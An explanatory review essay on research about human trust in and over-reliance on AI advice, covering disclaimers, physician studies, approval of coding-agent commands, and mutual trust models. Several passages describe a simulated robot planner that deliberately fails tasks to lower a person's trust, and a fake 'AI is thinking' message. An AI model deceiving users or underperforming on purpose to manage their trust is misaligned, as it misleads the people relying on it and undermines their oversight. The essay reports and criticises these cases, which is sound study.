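People often accept advice because it is in front of them and thinking takes effort. Designs that interrupt this habit are called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested some of them on decisions about nutrition. People had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or commit to their own answer first. Someone who has already worked out an answer needs little more effort to check the AI's, because she only has to notice whether the two differ.

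These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. But the better people performed with a system, the less they tended to trust and prefer it, which is a problem for a company that needs people to choose its product. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others, though they may have needed less help to begin with.

Having people answer first had the opposite effect in an experiment by Spillner and colleagues on predicting which students would drop out. In the experiment, 146 people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 152 saw the AI's prediction from the start. Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. If the people who saw the prediction from the start had accepted half of the wrong predictions, those who answered first would have accepted about 61%.

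Spillner and colleagues expected participants who cared little about the task to stick to their first answers. Instead, people who had spent time on a first answer seemed more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Alternatively, some participants may have already made the same mistake as the AI and taken its agreement as confirmation. The measure of over-reliance includes those cases, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The experiment had only four wrong predictions, so the result may also depend on which students the AI misjudged.

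Other evidence favours answering first. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to give their own reading first, and another in which people performed better when they answered first. Neither result is enough to show that people became better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Answering first also takes longer, with Spillner and colleagues' two-step group needing 16.4 minutes on average, against 13.8 for the other group. They suggest reserving the extra step for cases where the AI's confidence is low.

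### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three simpler remedies in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. For each task, they answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made good and bad advice appear about equally often.

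One group saw plain advice with a short explanation. For the other groups, the researchers changed the advice in one of these ways:

- **Disclaimer:** every answer ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighted uncertainty:** words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink, with red for those below about 37%.
- **Implicit answer:** the text argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

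The results for the law school questions cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the answer.

| What people saw | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
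| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers clearly lowered over-reliance. They may also have raised under-reliance, since people followed less of the helpful advice, but those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer group followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice, which would mean they were better at telling the two apart.

This success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so could not show which answers were wrong. The sentence may have prompted some people to reread the question, which can expose a bad argument. But the evidence is thin. The improvement only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues made without correcting for their number. It did not recur with the jars, where rereading helps little. Each participant also answered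 only four questions, and people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

With the jars, the implicit answer mainly discouraged people from using the advice. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to finish the calculation before they could see the advice, and many did not bother.

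Highlighting has a different weakness, which is that a model may give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, not because the answer is uncertain. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and did not use it significantly better.

None of the remedies significantly changed final accuracy. Across all the groups, people improved from 36.0% to 46.1% on the law school questions, but they would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was right. Their confidence also didn't indicate whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice, since it rose more when they had been wrong.

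Other research on general warnings is also discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, in which showing medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

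Organisations may still want disclaimers for legal protection, but that protection seems limited too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also cite a database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, so even people who have a lot to lose and have surely heard that chatbots make things up sometimes skip a check that would take minutes. The database can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

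### Telling users where a system fails

A warning that describes the situations in which a system fails could help people choose what to check. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions in three types of task, and the descriptions helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested disclosing an AI's limits to lay users. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions each. Each image came with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the pixels that mattered most. Beforehand, one group received only basic information. Other groups also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring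 or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

The group that learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the group given basic information, averaging 73 out of 100 compared with 67. Disclosing the weakness may have made the system seem more trustworthy, but this group had also received more information of every kind. People who saw both types of example without the warning did not differ reliably from those who saw them with it, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the warning itself changed trust.

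Ventura and colleagues also measured the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance on the lesions they saw. Disclosure narrowed this gap by some benchmarks but not others. The set of 15 lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap, while what they had read beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system matters more than information about it.

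Part of that contrast, however, would appear even if participants noticed no difference between the sets of lesions. If everybody gave every prediction a trust rating of 70, their ratings would be close to the AI's accuracy on one set and far from it on another. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Trust also came no closer to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. They did not have to accept or reject any predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure affected over-reliance, under-reliance or discrimination.

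A user needs to know where she is likely to fail as well as where the AI is. By Fok and Weld's standard, she should follow the AI only where she can expect it to do better than she would. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ma and colleagues argue for considering both the AI's and the user's chance of being right in each case. Under this approach, a display of the AI's uncertainty would come with guidance on the user's own strengths, though users may resist being told that they are bad at something.

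### Doctors working with language models

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

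In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave its opinion before the doctors gave theirs in one workflow and after them in another. Doctors in both workflows made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured separately how physicians used right and wrong advice. In their non-randomised study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then answered again.

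The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues' reported counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been even more accurate if they had accepted all its answers. How they used its advice depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| | Saw at least one supporting source | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
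| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the 15 cases where physicians gave up a right answer because a wrong one seemed to have support. The risk is real, but it was sensible to follow CORA when a source seemed to support its answer. In the 144 such cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121, so a physician with no other clue should have followed it every time.

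Physicians lost more by rejecting CORA's good advice than by following its bad advice. They missed 61 chances to correct a mistake and gave up 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. Even when no source seemed supportive, CORA was the one that was right in 50 of 75 cases. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 40 of those cases, so always following CORA would have given them ten more. They could not have known this during the study, and in a clinic, abandoning a correct diagnosis might do more harm than missing a correction.

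The study cannot show that the citations caused these choices. Every physician saw citations, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it.

Better-calibrated trust may not be enough for patients who consult a language model themselves, because the conversation may never produce the answer that the model could have given. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Those with a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources, although the models alone identified one in 94.9%. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the interaction between user and model.

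### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent takes actions, such as editing files and running commands, so its user has to review them beforehand. In August 2026 the coding agent Claude Code still asked many users for permission at each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

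Approving 97% of requests is not over-reliance if nearly all of them are harmless. To test whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

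Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had less reason to read carefully than a developer at work, because they were in a test environment where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. The drop over a session may be partly because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so account for more of the later responses.

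Even a careful developer might not find it worthwhile to read every command. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy work worth €1,000. Approving a command unread then costs 10 cents on average, while reading it for 15 seconds costs 25 cents if the developer's time is worth €60 an hour. Skipping the check makes sense each time, but if 1,000 developers each approve 100 commands a day, they can expect ten such accidents daily.

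Users review some requests more carefully than others. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. A plan comes up less often than a command and affects more of the work, so checking it is more likely to be worth the effort. Many of these rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plan, but they do show that people still read the plans. Users might therefore catch more errors if a tool asked them to approve fewer, larger decisions instead of every step.

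Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% for those with about ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

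The two trends are compatible if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, interrupting when something looks wrong. Their reliance could then be better calibrated, because they may have learned which actions need attention. But people who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session, and experienced users probably set different tasks. Without knowing which actions were mistakes, nobody can tell from these rates whether users interrupted the right ones.

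### When users copy one another

People also learn from watching colleagues how much to check a network's output. Two 2026 papers study this with mathematical models and simulations. Neither observed real users, so they can show what would happen under certain assumptions but not how often it happens in practice.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They form beliefs about the AI from the results. Checking shows them whether an answer was right, but answers they don't check tend to seem better than they were.

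When these users only learned from one another's experience, their levels of trust converged but average over-reliance stayed the same. Biswas then made accepting an answer more attractive to users whose neighbours had accepted theirs unchecked. With a poor AI and hard tasks, checking fell from 29% of choices to 0.2% as this social influence rose from zero to its strongest setting, because each user who stopped checking made stopping more attractive to their neighbours. Biswas compared three ways to reverse this collapse in checking, with social influence at a medium setting.

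| Change to the simulation | Choices to check | Average loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checks cost a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social pull reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Users see and copy others' checks | 100% | 0.07 |

Biswas concludes that showing people that others check works better than making checking easier. The simulation shows how easier checking could fail, since people would still tend to copy others who accept answers unchecked. But the ranking depends on the strengths Biswas chose for these tendencies. Biswas made the tendency to copy checking more than three times as strong as the tendency to copy unchecked acceptance, and weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. An office that displayed how often its staff verified AI answers might see a much smaller effect, or find that people clicked on sources just to be counted.

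The cost of checking matters more in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), where the quality of the AI can also change. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to monitor it. Both groups copy strategies that have worked well. Bashir and colleagues define trust as monitoring less often, so a user can trust a system and still check it occasionally.

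In one set of simulations, a safe system was worth 4 units to a user in each round, and the penalty for an unsafe one was too small to deter developers by itself. When monitoring took little from a user's payoff, users kept monitoring and developers made safe systems. When it took 0.5 units, behavior cycled. Users stopped monitoring because systems were safe, developers switched to unsafe ones, and users started monitoring again. When it took 1 unit, users gave up monitoring, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandoned the technology. Penalties larger than the extra cost of making a system safe could keep systems safe even when users adopted them without monitoring.

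One strategy in these simulations is practical for real users. A user checks every round until three in a row have been safe, and then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, she makes fewer than five checks on average, but she can still discover if the system gets worse.

Such spot checks cost very little in the earlier example, where the AI was right 98% of the time and checking every output cost more than it saved. Checking one output in ten at random would raise the user's average cost from €4.00 to €4.10. Of every 1,000 outputs, she would check 100 and expect to find two errors. If the AI's accuracy fell to 90%, she would expect to find ten, and would know to check every output again.

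## Whether trust runs in both directions

Disclaimers, confidence labels and spot checks help a user decide how far to rely on a network, but none of them depends on what the network can learn about the user. Huang and colleagues see the same limit in their own formula of certification and explanation, which they call a "one-way enhancement of confidence" from the network to its users. They add that researchers have explored the other direction much less.

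By the other direction they meant that users can help make a network trustworthy. Researchers who write about two-way or mutual trust often mean something else. If the dermatologist works with a network for a year, trust could run both ways in any of these senses:

- She corrects the network's mistakes, and it becomes more accurate.
- The system estimates how much she trusts it and changes its behaviour to suit.
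- The system estimates how far it should rely on her.
- Her trust in the system and its estimate of her affect each other.

### Users who correct the network

Huang and colleagues cite a tool by Tamagnini and colleagues that lets experts explore explanations of many individual outputs. An expert who finds a bad reason can report or fix it, much as Caruana and colleagues wanted to correct their pneumonia model's treatment of asthma.

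Users can also teach a system directly. *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for factory technicians that Intel researchers trained on the technicians' own demonstrations. When the researchers told one technician that the system learned best if he described what he was doing as he did it, he asked for a list of phrases he could say to help it learn. On another day, he hesitated when they asked him to show a bearing to the camera, because he had demonstrated his work many times and assumed they knew what a bearing looked like. They hadn't told him that they were training a new model on images of objects. Once the screen explained such changes, users reported less confusion. These observations come from one project, and the paper does not report how much the technicians' help improved the assistant's accuracy.

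Corrections improve a network only if they are right. In the earlier example of 100 lesions, the dermatologist overruled the network 12 times and was right six times. If the developers retrained the network on all 12 corrections, they would be training it on six errors. Biopsies would show which corrections were wrong, but doctors don't biopsy every lesion, so the developers would often need to estimate how reliable the dermatologist is.

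### Systems that adapt to a user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether an AI should give a doubtful user different information from a trusting one. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients from lists of symptoms.

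Trust predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the levels of the trust scale, trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with the share of advice people followed after first disagreeing with it. Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each trust level before calculating these correlations, which removes most of the variation between individuals, so the results aren't comparable with the much weaker correlation that Spillner and colleagues found.

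The researchers then had the AI adapt its explanations to each participant's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation (one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong). Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at moments of low trust by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

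The last experiment used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, instead of the simulated AI, and had 30 people in each group. The results below are for moments of low or high trust.

| | Same behaviour throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates added together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
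| Final decisions that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row is the most informative. If people followed right and wrong advice equally often, the two rates would add up to 100%, however much advice they followed. Any shortfall from 100% is the difference between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. That difference grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. In other experiments, one-sided explanations had mostly failed to produce this improvement.

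Part of the improvement may have come from how the researchers produced the counter-explanations. They ran the model ten times on each question and used an argument for the other answer only if one of the runs had reached it. A counter-explanation therefore appeared only when the model was inconsistent, which hinted that its answer might be wrong. The comparison is also harder to interpret than a simple randomised one, because the adapted explanations could change people's trust and therefore which moments counted as low or high trust.

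The bigger obstacle is knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the interaction record instead, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported. None of the methods detected moments of low or high trust better than a method that finds half of them and is wrong half the time it flags one. Participants also learned the right answer immediately after each problem, whereas dermatologists rarely get feedback that quickly.

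### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can change its user's trust by choosing what to do first. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm worked as a team to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table for points. Whenever the arm moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or take the object herself.

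| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If b is the probability the person gives the robot of succeeding with the glass, letting it try gains her 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average, which is positive only when b is above 75%. Letting it try with a bottle cannot lose her any points. Chen and colleagues assumed that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. In their model, someone who gives the robot a 50% chance with the glass lets it try about 5% of the time, and someone who gives it a 90% chance does so about 86% of the time.

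The robot's planning program cannot observe trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden state. It assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities after every move, using a model of how successes, failures and interventions affect trust. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected score. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Chen and colleagues fitted their model to data from 222 people, and it predicted people's choices only slightly better than a simpler model that ignored trust.

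The trust-based planner had the robot move the bottles first and the glass last. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, which was worth the most points. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants who saw the trust-based order took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often, and their teams scored more points. An experiment with a real robot and 20 people gave similar results. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefit seems to have come from the order, which left the riskiest object until people had seen the robot succeed.

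The robot never failed in these experiments, so any distrust of it was a mistake. But if a robot that was good with bottles and bad with glasses used the same order of tasks, people would not stop it from breaking the glass. Success on easy tasks justifies trust on hard ones only if it predicts success on them.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose with any object. The best plan, which nobody tried on real people, was to reach for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person didn't intervene, the planner inferred that trust was too high and had the robot deliberately fail with the bottles, so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass.

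### Systems that judge their users

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) calls a person's trust in a robot "natural trust" and a robot's estimate of someone else's trustworthiness "artificial trust". Most research concerns natural trust, but a robot needs artificial trust to divide up work with a person. If it succeeds with a wine glass 80% of the time and estimates that its human partner succeeds 95% of the time, it should leave the glass to her.

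A machine's estimate of a person's trustworthiness needs to change with circumstances. Centeio Jorge, in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, proposes that people's trustworthiness in joint work depends on how critical the task is and how long it lasts. Designers also have to decide which factors to include. In the framework of *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), the robot's trust in a person depends mainly on that person's safety and only secondarily on how well the task is going.

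A language model often has to assess a user's intent as well as their competence. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a question about exciting uses for fertiliser, which could come from a gardener or from someone who wants to build a bomb. They suggest that the system ask why the person wants to know before resorting to a standard refusal.

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) studied how models weigh such evidence about people. They gave five models from OpenAI and Google descriptions of a person and asked for a decision, such as how much to lend to a business owner or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions varied in the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as age, gender and religion. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations and asked 1,000 people the same questions.

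Models and people both responded to competence, kindness and honesty, but the models responded more strongly. On average, models rated highly competent managers 3.58 points higher than incompetent ones, while people rated them 1.57 points higher. In the loan scenario, competence correlated at 0.61 with GPT-5's decisions and at 0.18 with people's. People who thought someone competent also tended to think that person kind and honest, whereas the models judged the three traits more independently. This could help a system that has to distinguish a careless user from a malicious one.

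The models' decisions also depended on things that should not have mattered. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to men than to women, and describing the applicant as Jewish rather than Christian raised the loan by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. The ratings of managers and the babysitting decisions showed little such bias. Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent biases in people, but human biases were harder to detect because the study had only about 200 people, compared with about 1,700 simulations per model in each scenario. The models were also judging people in a description, not their users, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how a chatbot treats its users.

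Companies also write rules about whom their models should trust. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should treat operators, the businesses that build products on it, like a relatively trusted employer, and users, by default, like relatively trusted adult members of the public. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users' instructions.

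These rules assign trust by role and require no evidence about the individual. They mainly determine whose instructions take priority, rather than whose statements are likely to be true. A hospital that builds a chatbot may outrank the dermatologist who uses it, but she knows more about her patient.

### Trust that responds to trust

Centeio Jorge also proposes that an artificial agent's trust in a person affects that person's trust in the agent. For example, a system with little trust in its user might ask her to confirm every entry, and she might conclude that it is badly made or built to watch her. If she then skips its questions, that gives the system grounds to trust her even less. Openness could have the opposite effect, as it seems to have had on the technician who offered to learn phrases for the factory assistant. But one anecdote is weak evidence, and testing the idea would require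 an experiment that varied the system's trust in its users and measured their trust in the system.

Mutual trust is not always an improvement. Suppose trust is measured from 0 to 1, and the user deserves 0.9 while the system deserves 0.5. She starts by trusting the system at 0.8, and it starts by trusting her at 0.4. If each moves halfway towards the other's level of trust, both reach 0.6 and stay there. Their levels now match, but she trusts the system too much and it trusts her too little. Neither level depends on how well the user or the system performs, so none of this trust is warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

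*Trust should correspond to trustworthiness* (Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) represents trust as a belief about trustworthiness and defines mutual trust as appropriate when each teammate's belief matches how trustworthy the other actually is. This applies the usual standard for users' trust to both members of the team.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) gives a more elaborate formal account. Huang also led the survey that proposed the formula. The account builds on a theory that distinguishes several beliefs within trust. In competence trust, A believes B can do something. In disposition trust, A believes B is willing to do it. In dependence trust, A believes she needs B, or is at least better off relying on B. Either party can be a person or a machine.

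In one game used to illustrate trust, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the combined $15 into $40, then either share it equally or keep it all. If she doesn't invest, both keep what they have. A Bob who cares only about money will keep the $40, so an Alice who expects this won't invest, and both end up with less than the $20 each they would have had if she had invested and he had shared.

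The logic can state exact claims about such a game. One example, in its notation, is

P≥0.9 (true U richer(Bob, Alice))

P≥0.9 means "with probability at least 0.9", and U means "until". Since "true" always holds, "true until something happens" means that it happens eventually. The whole formula therefore means "With probability at least 0.9, Bob will eventually be richer than Alice." If Bob always keeps the money, this claim is true when Alice invests 90% of the time but false when she invests only 30% of the time.

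But Alice doesn't know Bob's strategy, so the logic adds probabilities for what each agent believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob will share, which is her degree of trust in his willingness. Investing is then worth $14 to her on average, compared with $10 for holding back. She should invest whenever her trust is above 50%. Agents' beliefs change as they observe one another's actions, and the logic can express claims such as "A will eventually trust B to complete the task with probability at least p."

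In principle, a verifier could check a claim about trust between a robot and its user before anyone built the robot. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik prove that no algorithm can check every such claim for every system, because beliefs may depend on an unlimited history. They also identify restricted versions of the problem that a computer can solve, some of them efficiently. The result would still depend on correct assumptions about how people form beliefs.

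### Can a machine trust, or be trusted?

In all these models, trust is a number that a machine can hold as easily as a person can. Some philosophers think this leaves out what distinguishes trust from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill. People can also rely on an enemy's habits or an alarm clock, but they are only disappointed if these fail, whereas they can feel betrayed if someone breaks their trust. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI has no feelings towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

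The argument against trust in either direction runs as follows:

1. Trust requires goodwill in the trusted party and vulnerability in the party who trusts.
2. A network has no goodwill towards its user, so she cannot trust it.
3. A network has nothing of its own to lose, so it cannot trust her.

Many researchers reject the idea that trust requires goodwill. But according to Mehrotra and colleagues, the philosopher Onora O'Neill includes goodwill in her account of appropriate trust, along with competence and reliability. For Mayer and colleagues, benevolence is one of three qualities that make someone trustworthy, and it matters more in some situations than in others. For example, a patient may trust a brilliant surgeon who doesn't care about her.

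In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) thinks that much writing about trust in AI, including Ryan's, oversimplifies the idea. He draws on Malle and Ullman's research into the words people use about trust, which fall into two groups: performance trust (whether something is reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). People mostly think about machines in terms of performance. If Wood is right, Baier's argument may rule out moral trust in a network but not performance trust.

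Wood thinks moral trust can apply to machines as well. He compares a weapon that hits every target with one that sometimes doesn't fire because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. The second weapon strikes less reliably but may deserve more moral trust. A follower of Baier could answer that the concern for civilians is the designers', so they are the ones to trust. This answer fits fairly well with Wood's suggestion that soldiers and doctors should initially see themselves as "handlers" of AI systems, like the handlers of working dogs, so that a human clearly remains responsible for what the system does.

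Watkins and colleagues describe AI systems as vulnerable because users can deceive, ignore or circumvent them. Bad demonstrations would indeed have spoiled the factory assistant, but the factory and its technicians would have borne the loss. A thermostat is vulnerable in the same sense, because someone can hold a match to it. A person who trusts a machine risks something, but when a machine "trusts" a person, the risk usually falls on other people. The premise that a network has nothing of its own to lose therefore looks stronger than the premise about goodwill.

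A simpler reply is to use the word "reliance" for both directions. A system relies on a user when it acts on what she tells it, and it needs neither feelings nor anything to lose to do so. The usual measures still apply, since a network over-relies on the dermatologist if it accepts her wrong corrections and under-relies on her if it rejects her right ones. Lerman and Dover make a similar concession when they call what they measured "emulated trust".

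Engineers lose little by this change of vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' planner would choose the same moves if its hidden state were called "expected reliance". But "reliance" can't describe everything that goes wrong between people and the organisations that run these systems. If a bank promised a loan applicant fair treatment and its network rejected him because of his postcode, he would have been mistaken to rely on the promise, and the bank would also have wronged him. His complaint would be against the bank, because it can make promises and be held responsible for breaking them.

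### Managing trust and manipulating it

A system that can estimate and change its user's trust could change it for bad reasons. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot shows how easily this can happen, even when nobody has programmed a robot to deceive. The planner found that deliberately failing with the bottles would lower the person's trust and save the glass, and the score included no penalty for giving the person false evidence about the robot's abilities.

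The plan also undermines the model that produced it. Chen and colleagues measure trust only as a belief about ability, reasoning that people won't expect a robot teammate to deceive them. A person who discovered that the robot had failed on purpose would start to expect deception, and the model couldn't then predict her behavior.

A warning would also keep the glass from breaking, so the robot doesn't need to deceive people for their own good. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm couldn't speak, but most systems can display a warning on a screen, so few designers can give the same reason for deceiving people.

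A better reply distinguishes true information from false. A counter-explanation gives users real reasons to doubt an answer, which they can weigh for themselves. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a false message. At moments of low trust, the screen showed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI did no extra reasoning. This message did not improve people's decisions, but a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust improved them without deceiving anyone.

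A selection of true information can still mislead. Under the adaptive design, a doubtful doctor sees only arguments for the AI's answer and a trusting doctor sees only arguments against it, although the answer and the evidence are the same. Srinivasan and Thomason say they don't condone using such methods to manipulate people, and they encourage designers to tell users that the system is modelling their trust. A useful test is whether a method still works after it is disclosed. A doctor who knew that the AI raised objections whenever she seemed too trusting could still find the objections helpful, but dropping bottles on purpose would stop working as soon as the person watching knew it was deliberate.

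The designer's goal matters at least as much as the method. Chen and colleagues also simulated a planner that maximised trust instead of the team's score. It sent the robot for the glass first, because people were most likely to step in then and because an early failure would reduce trust less than a later one. The team averaged −1.65 points with this planner, compared with −1.36 with the one that maximised the score and sometimes failed on purpose. A company that earns more when people use its product more has an incentive to build something like the trust-maximising planner. Its users might be unable to tell, since each message could be true.

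### When judging a user wrongs her

To decide how far to rely on a user, a system has to draw conclusions about her, partly from groups she belongs to, such as her age group or religion. If she gets a worse answer or a smaller loan because of her age or religion, the system's operator has treated her unfairly, and she may never find out. The loan decisions in Lerman and Dover's experiment show that this is a realistic worry.

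The obvious remedy is to judge people only on relevant evidence, such as a dermatologist's record on earlier lesions. This works best for competence, where someone can eventually check who was right, but the record has to be large enough. The dermatologist's 12 corrections, six of which were right, would have been too few for the network to estimate her accuracy well, because her true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

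Intent is much harder to judge, because bad intent is rare and, as in screening for rare cancers, most alarms will be false. If 10 of 10,000 people who ask about fertiliser want to make a bomb, a system that flags nine of them and 5% of the others will flag about 500 innocent people. Refusing to answer anyone it flags would insult 500 gardeners to stop nine dangerous people, who may look elsewhere. Watkins and colleagues suggest asking people what they are planning, which takes the gardeners a few seconds. A dangerous person can lie, so this approach suits information that would do limited harm in the wrong hands.

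When a system assigns trust by role, every user starts at the same level, and the system doesn't need to infer anyone's age, religion or character. But it also treats people alike when they differ in ways that matter. A toxicologist who asks about a lethal dose gets the same caution as any other user. If she could gain more trust by stating her profession, anyone could gain it by making the same claim.

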